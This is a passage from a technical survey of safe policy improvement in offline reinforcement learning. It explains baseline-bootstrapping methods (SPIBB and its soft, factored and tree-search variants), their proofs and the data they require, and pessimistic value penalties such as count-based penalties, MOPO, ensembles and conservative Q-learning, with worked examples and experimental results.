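This is called minimizing the robust baseline regret. The baseline scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero, which means it is no worse than the baseline whenever Ξ contains the true model. The solution can also follow the baseline in some states and depart from it in others.

The best policy may have to randomize. Suppose one action gains 1 over the baseline in the first of two admissible models and nothing in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing each half the time guarantees a gain of 1/2.

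The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Even finding the least favorable model for one given policy is NP-hard. If only the new policy mattered, we could pick the worst transition probabilities state by state. But the same probabilities also affect the baseline, so the least favorable model must make the new policy do badly and the baseline do well. Petrik and colleagues proved the result by encoding logical formulas in these two requirements, so that finding the least favorable model would also determine whether a formula has a solution.

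Their practical algorithm assumes that the log gives the exact transition probabilities for the baseline's own actions. The baseline then earns the same return in every admissible model, and the problem can be solved efficiently. It did best in most cases on a simulated battery-trading problem, although these results average only five runs. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline gives every action some probability, the assumption removes all the uncertainty and the method reduces to plain reinforcement learning.

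### Baseline bootstrapping

Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping, or SPIBB, gives up the exact optimum for a simple rule. The operator chooses a threshold N∧, and every state-action pair that occurs fewer than N∧ times in the log counts as uncertain. The new policy must give each uncertain action the same probability as the baseline does, but it can redistribute the remaining probability among the other actions. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling a log or using one estimate to correct another, as a Bellman update does.

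If Q is the current value estimate, the new policy in state s is:

- π′(a | s) = π_b(a | s) if the pair (s, a) is uncertain;
- π′(a | s) = the baseline's total probability for all well-recorded actions, if a has the highest Q among them;
- π′(a | s) = 0 for the other well-recorded actions.

In one example, a state has four actions and the threshold is N∧ = 10. An earlier program that seldom chose actions C or D produced most of the log.

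| Action | Baseline probability | Records | Estimated value | Plain greedy | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 40 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 5.0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The plain greedy policy always picks C because of three lucky records. SPIBB leaves C and D at their baseline probabilities and moves the 0.4 from A to B. By the current estimates, the state's value rises from 1.78 under the baseline to 1.86. The gain of 0.08 comes entirely from A and B, whose estimates rest on 90 records. If C is really worth −3, the greedy policy earns −3, the baseline 0.18 and SPIBB 0.26, so SPIBB still gains 0.08 over the baseline.

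SPIBB uses this step in a procedure called policy iteration. Starting from the baseline, it computes the current policy's Q-values in the estimated model, applies the rule in every state to get a new policy, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Laroche and colleagues proved that the procedure converges to the policy with the highest return in the estimated model among those that obey the constraint. It takes about as much computing time as policy iteration without the constraint.

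### The guarantee and its proof

Let M̂ be the estimated model, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and V_max an upper limit on the size of any return. With probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy π satisfies ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ, where

ζ = [4 V_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (2/N∧) ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

The first term allows for errors in the estimated model. It grows with the effective length of an episode, 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps at γ = 0.95. The factor 2^|S| appears because the error bound has to cover every subset of next states, but its logarithm, which is what enters the bound, grows only in proportion to |S|. Quadrupling N∧ halves the first term.

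The second term is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. It is never negative, because the baseline obeys the constraint, so the algorithm could have returned it. If the predicted improvement exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

Raising the threshold N∧ reduces the allowance for error but makes more pairs uncertain, which leaves less room for improvement. SPIBB returns the baseline if N∧ exceeds every count in the log, and becomes plain learning if N∧ is zero. An earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues bounded the loss from plain learning by the error of the pair with the fewest records. That bound was useless in all of Laroche and colleagues' experiments because some pairs had hardly any records. SPIBB's bound uses N∧, which the user sets, so a few rare pairs do not spoil it.

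The proof has four steps:

1. It combines each well-recorded action with what follows into one extended action, called an option. The option continues while the baseline picks uncertain actions and ends when the policy next has a free choice. All policies that obey the constraint behave identically inside an option and differ only in which options they choose.
2. Every available option starts with a well-recorded action, so the log contains at least N∧ examples of it. A concentration inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated outcomes of all options are within ε of the truth, where ε is the square root in the theorem.
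3. At each step, errors in the reward and in the next state together change the estimated value by at most 2εV_max. Adding up these errors with discounting gives at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ) for any policy that obeys the constraint.
4. This bound applies to both the new policy and the baseline. The true difference between them can therefore fall short of the estimated difference by at most twice this amount, which is the first term of ζ.

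The second step requires the baseline to have produced the log, since otherwise the recorded examples of an option would not show its outcomes in the right proportions. The log in the four-action example does not meet this requirement. The theorem also requires a finite set of states that capture everything relevant, and importance sampling does not need this. But SPIBB avoids the product of ratios. For a fixed V_max, its error term grows linearly with the effective episode length, while the amount of data that importance sampling needs can grow exponentially with that length.

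At the thresholds researchers use in practice, the first term is much larger than any possible return, so the support for SPIBB at those settings comes from experiments.

### A relaxed rule without a proof

Strict SPIBB keeps uncertain actions at their baseline probability even when they look bad. Laroche and colleagues also tested a relaxed variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. It goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. An uncertain action gets at most its baseline probability, and the first well-recorded action gets all the remaining probability. In the example, C keeps its 0.2, B receives 0.8 and D drops to zero.

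The proof no longer applies, because the policy does not follow the baseline on uncertain actions. D may be an excellent action whose single record turned out badly, and the relaxed rule would discard it. The variant nevertheless did better than the strict one in most experiments. A competent baseline seldom takes poor actions, so an action with few records is more likely to be poor, and removing it usually helps. The relaxed rule might be a worse choice if the operator plans to collect more data with the new policy and train again, since a discarded action gets no further records.

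### Results on small problems

In the 25-cell grid described earlier, an episode ends with a reward of 1 when the policy reaches the opposite corner. With γ = 0.95, the best policy has an expected return of 0.6, equivalent to arriving after about ten steps. The baseline has an expected return of 0.4, equivalent to about eighteen steps. Laroche and colleagues tested datasets of 10 to 10,000 episodes.

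The 1% CVaR of both SPIBB variants stayed at or above the baseline's performance in all but one case: the strict variant fell slightly below it with a low threshold and only ten episodes. With the threshold N∧ set to 20, both variants were safe by this measure and came close to the best policy on large datasets. A method that lowers the reward for rare actions matched the relaxed variant's average performance, but only for a narrow range of penalties, and it produced some very bad policies when data were scarce.

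Two other competitors did poorly. High Confidence Policy Improvement was nearly safe but stayed well short of the optimum. Its best setting was δ = 0.9, which requires only 10% confidence. An algorithm that maximized worst-case performance, without comparing it with the baseline's, did even worse than plain learning. Its policies were predictable but earned no reward, because they stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were plentiful, and never went to the goal.

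Laroche and colleagues next used randomly generated problems with 50 states and four actions, each action leading to one of four possible next states. They built baselines of different quality, scored from 0 for uniformly random behavior to 1 for the best policy. With a poor baseline of 0.1, plain learning and the reward penalty beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs. SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets, where it kept copying a policy that was easy to improve on. With a good baseline of 0.9, only the SPIBB variants remained safe in the worst 1% of runs.

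"Safe" is used loosely here. In the paper, a loss of half the gap between the baseline and the best policy counts as within the theorem's tolerance. For the 0.9 baseline, this loss is 5% of the gap between random and optimal performance.

Laroche and colleagues also tested the theorem's assumption about the source of the data by having a uniformly random policy collect the log on the grid, while SPIBB still fell back on the old baseline. Both variants again beat their competitors, but they were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the log held at most 20 episodes. The strict rule now did slightly better than the relaxed one. This fits the explanation for the relaxed rule's earlier success, because under random data collection a low count no longer suggests that an action is poor.

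### SPIBB with a neural network

SPIBB can also work without an explicit model by changing the target of the Q-learning update:

r + γ Σ over uncertain a′ of π_b(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + γ [baseline's total probability of well-recorded actions] × max over well-recorded a′ of Q(s′, a′)

If the next state is the four-action state, the update target is r + 5.0γ in ordinary Q-learning and r + 1.86γ in SPIBB. The inflated estimate for C still contributes 0.2 × 5.0 = 1.0 to the SPIBB value, so the rule reduces the overestimation without removing it. Laroche and colleagues proved that, for problems with finitely many states, this update leads to the same Q-values as the model-based version.

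SPIBB-DQN applies these targets to a neural network. In continuous problems exact states almost never recur, so the algorithm uses pseudo-counts instead of counts. For a given state and action, each record of the same action adds 1 − d to the pseudo-count, where d is the distance between the record's state and the given one, or nothing if d is 1 or more. Ten records at a distance of 0.3 therefore count as seven. This works only if the same action has similar effects in nearby states, and Laroche and colleagues chose a task where that assumption is reasonable.

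The task was to steer a simulated helicopter across a square, using nine combinations of thrust, despite random disturbances. Leaving the square earned a reward between −1 and 10, depending on the distance from a target corner, and flying too fast ended the episode with a reward of −1. The researchers created the baseline by adding randomness to the choices of a partly trained network. For each setting, they generated 20 datasets and trained 15 networks on each dataset.

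Without the constraint, the average policy was much worse than the baseline, and the worst 10% of policies scored as low as the task allows. SPIBB-DQN improved on the baseline's average with thresholds of 1 or more, and on its 10% CVaR with thresholds of 8 or more. A preliminary test on one dataset of 10,000 transitions showed that some of this risk came from randomness in training. The ordinary algorithm produced very different policies depending on the random seed, while SPIBB-DQN was stable with thresholds of 4 or more.

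### When nobody knows the baseline policy

SPIBB, like importance sampling, needs action probabilities that may be unknown. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) replaces them with the frequencies in the log, N(s, a)/N(s), where N(s) is the number of records from state s. In states that never occur in the log, the estimate gives all actions equal probability.

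The gap between the new policy and the true baseline then has two parts. One is the gap between the new policy and the estimated baseline, which the SPIBB theorem covers if we treat the estimate as the policy that produced the log. The other is the gap between the estimated and true baselines, which depends on how differently they visit states and actions. With N recorded episodes, the permitted loss becomes

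ζ + [2 R_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (3 |S| |A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

where R_max is the largest possible reward and the failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′. Raising N∧ does not shrink the new term. Simão and colleagues point out that this has to be so, since otherwise we could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect to match that policy. The term also depends on the number of episodes instead of transitions, because the states within an episode depend on one another. For a problem with 50 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1, it is still about 16 after 2,000 episodes with δ′ = 0.025.

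The experiments were more encouraging. On the random 50-state problems with good baselines, SPIBB with an estimated baseline averaged slightly higher than SPIBB with the true one. Simão and colleagues suggest that estimation errors sometimes favor good actions, and that when they favor bad ones, the algorithm can avoid the affected states. With very small datasets, however, its worst results were close to those of the estimated baseline, which were considerably worse than the true baseline's performance. The difference largely disappeared with datasets of about 100 episodes.

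On the harder helicopter task, Simão and colleagues trained policies on 1,000 datasets of each size and estimated the baseline with a neural network that predicted the recorded actions. The true baseline scored 2.27 on average. Each figure in the table's "1% quantile" columns is the score that 1% of policies fell below.

| Method | Better than baseline, 3,000 transitions | Average | 1% quantile | Better than baseline, 10,000 transitions | Average | 1% quantile |
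|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated baseline alone | 0.2% | 1.47 | 0.75 | 3.2% | 1.88 | 1.34 |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 1.90 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 2.29 | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| Reward penalty | 0.6% | 0.37 | −0.99 | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Double DQN | 0.1% | −0.77 | −1.00 | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

With 3,000 transitions, about 42% of the policies that relied on an estimated baseline failed to beat the true baseline, compared with 7% when SPIBB used the true baseline. An operator with a small log therefore has good reason to record the existing controller's action probabilities. With 10,000 transitions, the reward penalty had a higher average than SPIBB with an estimated baseline, but a far lower 1% quantile. A soft variant of SPIBB, which limits changes to each action according to its uncertainty, did better than the ordinary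 version with both the true and the estimated baseline.

### Changing what the policy falls back on

Falling back on the baseline also preserves its mistakes. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore removes dangerous actions from both the baseline and the new policy. The user specifies the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions are possible. For each action, the algorithm computes the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the least favorable admissible model and the safest choices afterward. It forbids actions whose chance is too low and divides their baseline probability equally among the remaining actions. The guarantee is then of improvement relative to this modified baseline.

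In four simulated problems, with 1,000 runs each, the restriction generally improved both the average and the 1% CVaR, especially with little data. In the largest problem, a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with the restriction did better than the average run without it at every dataset size.

Another way to improve SPIBB is to make fewer pairs uncertain. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool records from pairs that the user knows to share the same probabilities, even if their values are unknown. If a burner valve sticks equally often at every outdoor temperature, and its setting otherwise has the same possible effects, seven records from mild days and six from cold days together pass a threshold of 10. Combined with techniques for removing actions that no optimal policy would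 take, pooling reduced the amount of data needed by several orders of magnitude in their experiments.

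## How much data the improvement guarantees require

The SPIBB theorem gives the permitted loss ζ for a chosen threshold N∧. An operator who already knows how much loss is tolerable can solve the same formula for the threshold. Nobody knows before training how much improvement the estimated model will predict, so the calculation leaves that term out:

N∧ = [32 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²)] × ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ )

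In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) worked out how much data the guarantees require for Wet Chicken, a standard test problem with 25 states and five actions. A boat drifts down a river toward a waterfall. It earns more reward the closer it gets, but if it goes over the edge it starts again at the far end of the river. With γ = 0.95, returns lie between 0 and 80. The expected return is 43.1 for the best policy, 20.7 for a uniformly random policy and 29.5 for the baseline, which steers for the middle of the river and acts at random 20% of the time.

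Scholl and colleagues give a threshold of 1,832,114 observations per state-action pair for a permitted loss of 8 at δ = 0.05. Their printed formula omits the square on V_max, and their threshold matches the correct formula only if δ is 0.95. With V_max = 20 and δ = 0.05, the correct formula gives about 2.07 million.

This baseline takes each non-preferred action only 4% of the time, so the boat would have to visit a state about 52 million times before one alternative action qualified. With any realistic log, SPIBB would return the baseline, so Scholl and colleagues left it out of their test of the guarantees. The tolerance is also generous, since a loss of 8 would bring the baseline down to 21.5, barely better than acting at random.

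The logarithm in this example is 25.8, of which the number of states contributes 17.3 and δ only 3.0. Extra confidence therefore requires little more data, and reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the threshold by only 9%. Halving the permitted loss quadruples the threshold. Episode length has the largest effect, because the threshold depends on the effective length 1/(1 − γ) both directly and through V_max, which usually grows with it. When it does, doubling that length for a fixed ζ multiplies the threshold by 16.

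### Soft baseline bootstrapping

SPIBB treats an action with N∧ records as known and an action with one record fewer as unknown. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this cutoff with a budget. Each state-action pair has an error e(s, a), equal to a constant divided by √N(s, a), and in every state the new policy must satisfy

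Σ over a of e(s, a) | π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) | ≤ ε

In the earlier four-action example, A had 50 records, B had 40 and C had three. If the constant is 1, moving a probability of 0.1 from A to B uses 0.030 of the budget, and moving it from A to C uses 0.072. The policy can therefore shift more than twice as much probability to B as to C. It may still shift probability to C, because C's three lucky records give an estimated value of 5.0. If C is really worth −3 and A is worth 1, shifting 0.1 from A to C lowers the expected value by 0.4. Strict SPIBB would not allow this shift, whereas the budget only limits its size.

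On the random 50-state problems with a good baseline, the soft method beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Nadjahi and colleagues also tested baselines of different quality and found that, in the worst 0.1% of runs, the soft method fell slightly below the baseline only with the best baseline and fewer than 20 recorded episodes. On the helicopter task, it also beat SPIBB and was less sensitive to its settings.

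### The gap in the proof

Nadjahi and colleagues offered two safety theorems. One requires the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, judged by the baseline's estimated Q-values. The algorithm meets this condition if it stops after one round of policy iteration, but not necessarily if it continues. The theorem for the full algorithm drops the condition and instead assumes that uncertainty grows slowly along a trajectory. For some constant κ below 1/γ, and for every state and action,

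expected error at the next state and action ≤ κ × e(s, a)

where the baseline picks the next action. With γ = 0.95, the expected error may grow by at most about 5% per step.

In a simple counterexample from Scholl and colleagues, a state has one action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the log contains N visits to the first state, each final state has about N/n visits, so its error is about √n times the first state's. An uneven split makes the average error larger. Two final states are enough to violate the assumption at γ = 0.95, because the ratio of errors is then about √2, or 1.41, and the limit is 1.05. More data would not help, because the ratio does not depend on N.

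Such branching is common. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random 50-state problems, and for discount factors above 0.6 they found no combination of baseline and dataset that satisfied the assumption everywhere. Meanwhile, other researchers had repeated the claim that the method was provably safe.

The theorem with the stricter condition needed a correction too. Its proof applied Hoeffding's inequality to Q-values computed from the estimated model, which are not averages of independent observations. Scholl and colleagues used the average return recorded after each state-action pair instead. Their repaired algorithm keeps the error budget and also requires the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline in every state, judged by these averages. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most

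ε G_max / (1 − γ)

where G_max is an upper limit on the size of any return. The theorem still assumes that the returns recorded for each pair are independent, which is not true of overlapping stretches of one long record.

An algorithm with a faulty proof can still be safe in practice. Across 10,000 runs on each of two benchmarks, the original soft method did slightly better than the repaired one. Another variant without a proof performed best in the SPIBB family, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. It counts a change against the budget only when the policy raises an action's probability, so the policy can drop doubtful actions without using any of the budget.

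### What the provable methods certify

Scholl and colleagues then chose settings that would give meaningful guarantees on Wet Chicken. For the repaired algorithm they set ε to 0.01, which permits a loss of 8 when G_max = 40. They tested one version based on Hoeffding's inequality and one based on the empirical Bernstein inequality.

They also tested DUIPI, an older method that lowers each Q-value by a multiple of its estimated standard deviation. Its bound is less rigorous because it ignores correlations between the estimates and assumes the Q-values are normally distributed. The "worst 1%" columns give the 1% CVaR over 10,000 runs. The baseline's expected return is 29.5.

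| Steps in the log | Repaired soft method (Hoeffding), worst 1% | Repaired soft method (Bernstein), worst 1% | Certified value, both versions | DUIPI, worst 1% | DUIPI, certified value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
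| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The bounds held in every run, although the settings allowed them to fail in 1% of runs, or about 100 times in 10,000. This suggests that they are looser than necessary. Up to 50,000 steps, DUIPI only reproduced the baseline without its random actions. Its certified value matched the baseline at 100,000 steps and clearly exceeded it at 500,000, an average of 4,000 records for each of the 125 state-action pairs.

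The repaired soft method cannot certify an improvement, because its theorem only limits the loss in performance. Tightening that limit also lowers performance. With a million steps, halving ε raised the certified value to 25.5 but lowered the Bernstein version's 1% CVaR from 35.4 to 33.2. Reducing δ to 0.001 lowered the CVaR only to 34.9.

### Splitting transitions into two-way choices

The factor 2^|S|, which allows for every subset of next states, makes the SPIBB threshold grow in proportion to the number of states. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) avoid this factor by rewriting each transition as a series of choices between two outcomes.

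Suppose a burner setting leads to a room temperature of 18, 19, 20 or 21 degrees, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The rewritten model first branches between 18 degrees and anything warmer, then between 19 and anything warmer, and finally between 20 and 21. Each branch has probability one half, and multiplying along a path gives the original probability. The intermediate states add no reward or discounting, so every policy keeps its value. The rewriting adds no information to the log and is used only in the proof, so the algorithm does not change.

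The rewritten model has at most |S|²|A| states, but each action has only two possible outcomes. The threshold becomes

N∧ = [32 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²)] × ln( 8 |S|² |A|² / δ )

which grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues compared the two formulas for problems with four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = ζ = 0.1. With 100 states, the original formula gives about 100 million records per state-action pair and the new one about 21 million. Their text puts the difference at a factor of ten for problems of around this size, but the formulas give 4.8. With 1,000 states, the thresholds are about 900 million and 27 million.

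A choice between two outcomes also allows a tighter error bound. If every probability is equally likely beforehand, the counts of the two outcomes give a beta distribution for the true probability, and a computer can find the required threshold numerically. For 100 states, the threshold is about 16 million records per pair. Wienhöft and colleagues call even the improved figures infeasible in practice. The new formulas reduce only the logarithm, and the factor multiplying it is already 1.28 million in this example. For Wet Chicken with a permitted loss of 8, the two-outcome formula still requires about 1.2 million records per pair.

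To test the practical benefit, Wienhöft and colleagues picked a threshold for ordinary SPIBB, calculated the loss it permits, and used their own bounds to find smaller thresholds that permit the same loss. On the 25-cell grid, the policy trained with the beta bound began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data.

### Using known structure

An operator who knows something about how the environment works can reduce the data requirement even more. Simão and Spaan (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments*, consider states made up of several features, such as the temperatures of three rooms in a row. The first room shares a wall only with the second, so its next temperature does not depend directly on the third. To predict the first room's next temperature, the algorithm can use every record with the same temperatures in the first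 two rooms, whatever the third room's temperature was.

The effect is much larger in a bigger building. Ten rooms in a row with ten temperature levels each have 10 billion joint states. If each room's next temperature depends only on its current temperature, its neighbors' temperatures and which of ten burner settings is used, 82,000 small distributions describe the whole building. At δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the SPIBB formula would be about 7 billion without this structure and about 21 with it. But the errors for the ten rooms can add up, so each distribution has to be ten times as accurate, which takes 100 times as many records. With that adjustment, the figure to compare with 7 billion is about 2,100.

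In Simão and Spaan's experiments, their method needed up to ten times less data than ordinary SPIBB. It can also introduce an action that the baseline never takes in a given state, if the log shows the action's effects in other states that share the relevant features. Ordinary SPIBB cannot do this, so it cannot improve on a deterministic baseline. The guarantee assumes that the user knows which features depend on which. Their follow-up, *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (2019), combines the method with algorithms that learn these dependencies.

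In tests of their two techniques, Engelen and colleagues found that pooling records reduced the amount of data needed by more than a factor of 100 on the grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Removing useless actions in advance reduced it about as much in Pac-Man, where there was nothing to pool, but had no effect in three of the five test problems.

The removal step needs no data, only a list of which transitions are possible. The algorithm calculates the best return a policy can guarantee from each state, even if every random event goes against it. It also calculates the highest return possible after each action if every random event goes well. If some policy guarantees a return of at least −10 and a certain burner setting cannot do better than −12 even with perfect luck, no optimal policy uses that setting. A more exact test, which takes the shared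 probabilities into account, proved impractical. One solver took six hours to show that a single state-action pair on the grid could not be removed, and another had not finished after twelve.

Pooling also spreads any chance error in an estimate to every state that shares the estimate. In three of the test problems, the worst runs with pooling fell further below the baseline than those with ordinary SPIBB.

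### Computing policies for very large problems

Even with enough data, SPIBB is slow in large problems because it calculates a policy for every state. Its running time grows with the square or cube of the number of states, depending on the implementation. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) plans only for the current state. Its algorithm simulates many possible futures in the estimated model, taking uncertain actions with the baseline's probabilities and increasingly choosing the best of the other actions. The resulting policy provably converges to SPIBB's as the number of simulations grows.

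They tested the tree search on a simulated network in which an administrator can restart one machine at a time. Two implementations of SPIBB could handle at most 10 and 12 machines. The tree search improved on the baseline with 35 machines, or about 34 billion states, and took about 12 seconds per decision. Only 4% of the actions had enough records to be changed, even with a threshold of just five. Tree search saves computing time but does not reduce the amount of data required. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* therefore combines it with factored models, and *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*, by Bianchi, Castellini and colleagues, adds a faster version of SPIBB that does not use tree search.

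*Deep SPI* (2025) gives a bound for learned models of the environment. The number of samples it requires does not depend on the number of states, but it grows with the square of the average episode length. This is enough data to measure the model's prediction errors reliably, but it does not ensure that they are small, as they must be for the guarantee to be useful.

### Setting the threshold by hand

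Because the required thresholds are so high, researchers usually choose N∧ themselves, as Galesloot and colleagues still did in 2026. In Scholl and colleagues' main experiments, the best threshold for Wet Chicken was 7. At that threshold, the theorem's bound on the loss is about 4,350, while returns range from 0 to 80. The allowance for error in the estimated transition probabilities is 2.7, and any allowance of 2 or more includes every possible model. For the soft methods, the best setting was δ = 1, which only requires a guarantee to hold with a probability of at least zero.

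Engelen and colleagues note that all the losses in their experiments stayed within the permitted range, but with N∧ = 200 and δ = 0.05, that range allowed losses of up to 2,895 in a taxi simulation and 41 in rock-paper-scissors. No policy could have exceeded the rock-paper-scissors limit, because a player who wins or loses one point in each of 20 rounds can finish at most 40 points behind another.

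The experiments that support hand-picked thresholds depend on a simulator. Scholl and colleagues chose a threshold of 7 by trying several values and measuring how well the resulting policies performed in the simulated river. An operator who has only a log cannot do this, and a threshold that works for one system may not work for another. Raising the threshold makes a policy more cautious. In rock-paper-scissors, going from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the losses in the worst runs, although the theorem still permitted a loss of 19 points at 1,000.

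## Lowering the estimated value of poorly supported actions

SPIBB restricts the policy without changing the value estimates. Other methods, which researchers call pessimistic, lower the estimates where there is little data, so that the maximum in the Bellman update no longer selects an action because of a few lucky records. The policy can then simply choose the action with the highest estimated value.

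### Penalties based on counts

In a problem small enough for a table, the simplest method subtracts a penalty from each reward before running Q-learning:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − κ / √N(s, a)

N(s, a) is again the number of records of action a in state s, and the user sets κ. The penalty shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error as N(s, a) grows. Because the penalty is part of the reward, Bellman updates also lower the estimated value of actions that lead to poorly recorded states. With γ = 0.95, if every action a policy takes has 100 records, the penalties lower the policy's estimated value by 2κ in total.

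The earlier four-action example suggests why such a penalty worked only within a narrow range in Laroche and colleagues' grid. Actions A, B, C and D had 50, 40, 3 and 1 records and estimated values of 1.0, 1.2, 5.0 and 0.2. If we apply the penalty once, C ranks highest until κ reaches about 9.1. B then ranks highest until κ reaches 12, above which A does, because its ten extra records outweigh B's higher estimated value.

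Theory can supply a κ, but a very large one. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bound the sampling error of one Bellman update by

( C_r + 2γ C_T R_max / (1 − γ) ) / √N(s, a)

where R_max is the largest possible reward and C_r and C_T are constants for the noise in rewards and transitions. If the penalty is at least this large for every pair, all the estimated values of a policy lie below the true ones, with high probability. With both constants and R_max equal to 1 and γ = 0.95, κ has to be 39. A pair then needs 1,521 records before its penalty falls to 1, which is as much as the policy can earn in a step.

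A cruder rule assigns the worst possible value to every state-action pair with too few records. If the heating controller's hourly reward never falls below −10, no return can be lower than −10/(1 − 0.95) = −200, so the rule assigns −200 to each rarely tried burner setting. Unlike SPIBB, it does this even when the baseline would choose the action. If the caretaker shuts the boiler off in an emergency that occurred twice in the log, SPIBB keeps that response, while this rule makes it look like the worst choice available.

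### Penalties from a learned model

For continuous problems, where counts are of little use, MOPO, an algorithm from 2020, relies on disagreement between models instead. It trains several neural networks on the log to predict the next state and the reward, then trains a policy on episodes that the networks simulate. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the penalized reward as

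r̃(s, a) = mean predicted reward − η × standard deviation of the predicted changes in state

Suppose five networks predict that burner setting 5 will warm a room by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 degrees, and that setting 9 will warm it by 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 degrees. The standard deviations are 0.06 and 0.71, so the penalty for setting 9 is eleven times as large. MOReL, from the same year, ends a simulated episode with a large negative reward when the networks disagree by more than a threshold. Like the model-based bootstrap interval, both methods miss any error that the models share.

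Jackson and colleagues tested ten algorithms on nine datasets from D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots and mazes that became the field's standard benchmark. On every dataset that did not involve walking or running, the model-based methods MOPO, MOReL and COMBO ranked sixth at best and never beat plain imitation. Researchers had originally tested these methods only on locomotion and had given them the simulator's rule for when an episode ends, which an operator with only a log would not have. The methods did badly partly because of how they trained their policies. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's simulated data but trained the policy with a newer algorithm, the combination beat the older model-based methods on six of the nine datasets.

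### The lowest of several estimates

A method without a model of the environment can train several Q-networks and use the lowest of their estimates in each update:

r + γ × min over n of Qₙ(s′, a′)

Taking the minimum of several networks' value estimates reverses the bias described by the optimizer's curse. With independent standard normal errors, the lowest of ten estimates is on average as far below the true value as the highest is above it. Where data are plentiful, the networks' estimates should be similar, so taking the minimum should lower the estimated value only slightly.

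The errors of real networks are far from independent, because the networks all learn from the same log and usually train toward the same target. Kumar and colleagues compared the values that such ensembles predicted with the returns their policies earned on Hopper, the one-legged robot. On one dataset, the lowest of two estimates was too high by 3.7 million, and the lowest of twenty was too high by 24,000. On another, the lowest of twenty was still too high by 885,000.

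A later method, EDAC, adds a loss term that discourages the networks from agreeing on how the value changes with the action. The term penalizes the inner products of their gradients with respect to the action, so the penalty is largest when all their value estimates rise in the same direction. This can improve scores substantially. *UNIQ* (2026) reprints results from a public code library, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and an expert 100. On Hopper data from a half-trained policy, a plain ensemble called SAC-N scored 40.8 and EDAC scored 101.7. On data from that policy's earlier training, SAC-N scored 100.3 and EDAC scored 99.7. EDAC is also slow to train. In Jackson and colleagues' implementation, a training run took 20.8 minutes, compared with 3.1 for one of the simplest methods.

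### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, needs no counts, model or ensemble. Kumar and colleagues add a term to the loss that pushes down the values of the actions the target policy would take and pushes up those of the recorded actions. With π for the target policy and μ for the behavior policy, the loss is

α ( E[Q(s, a)] with a from π − E[Q(s, a)] with a from μ ) + ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − Bellman target)² ]

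All the states and the last term's actions come from the logged data. The last term is the ordinary Q-learning loss, which fits the values to that data. The number α sets how strongly the first part distorts the fit.

In a table, we can solve for the result exactly. Within a state, action a contributes

α [π(a | s) − μ(a | s)] Q + ½ μ(a | s) (Q − target)²

to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives

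Q(s, a) = Bellman target − α [ π(a | s) / μ(a | s) − 1 ]

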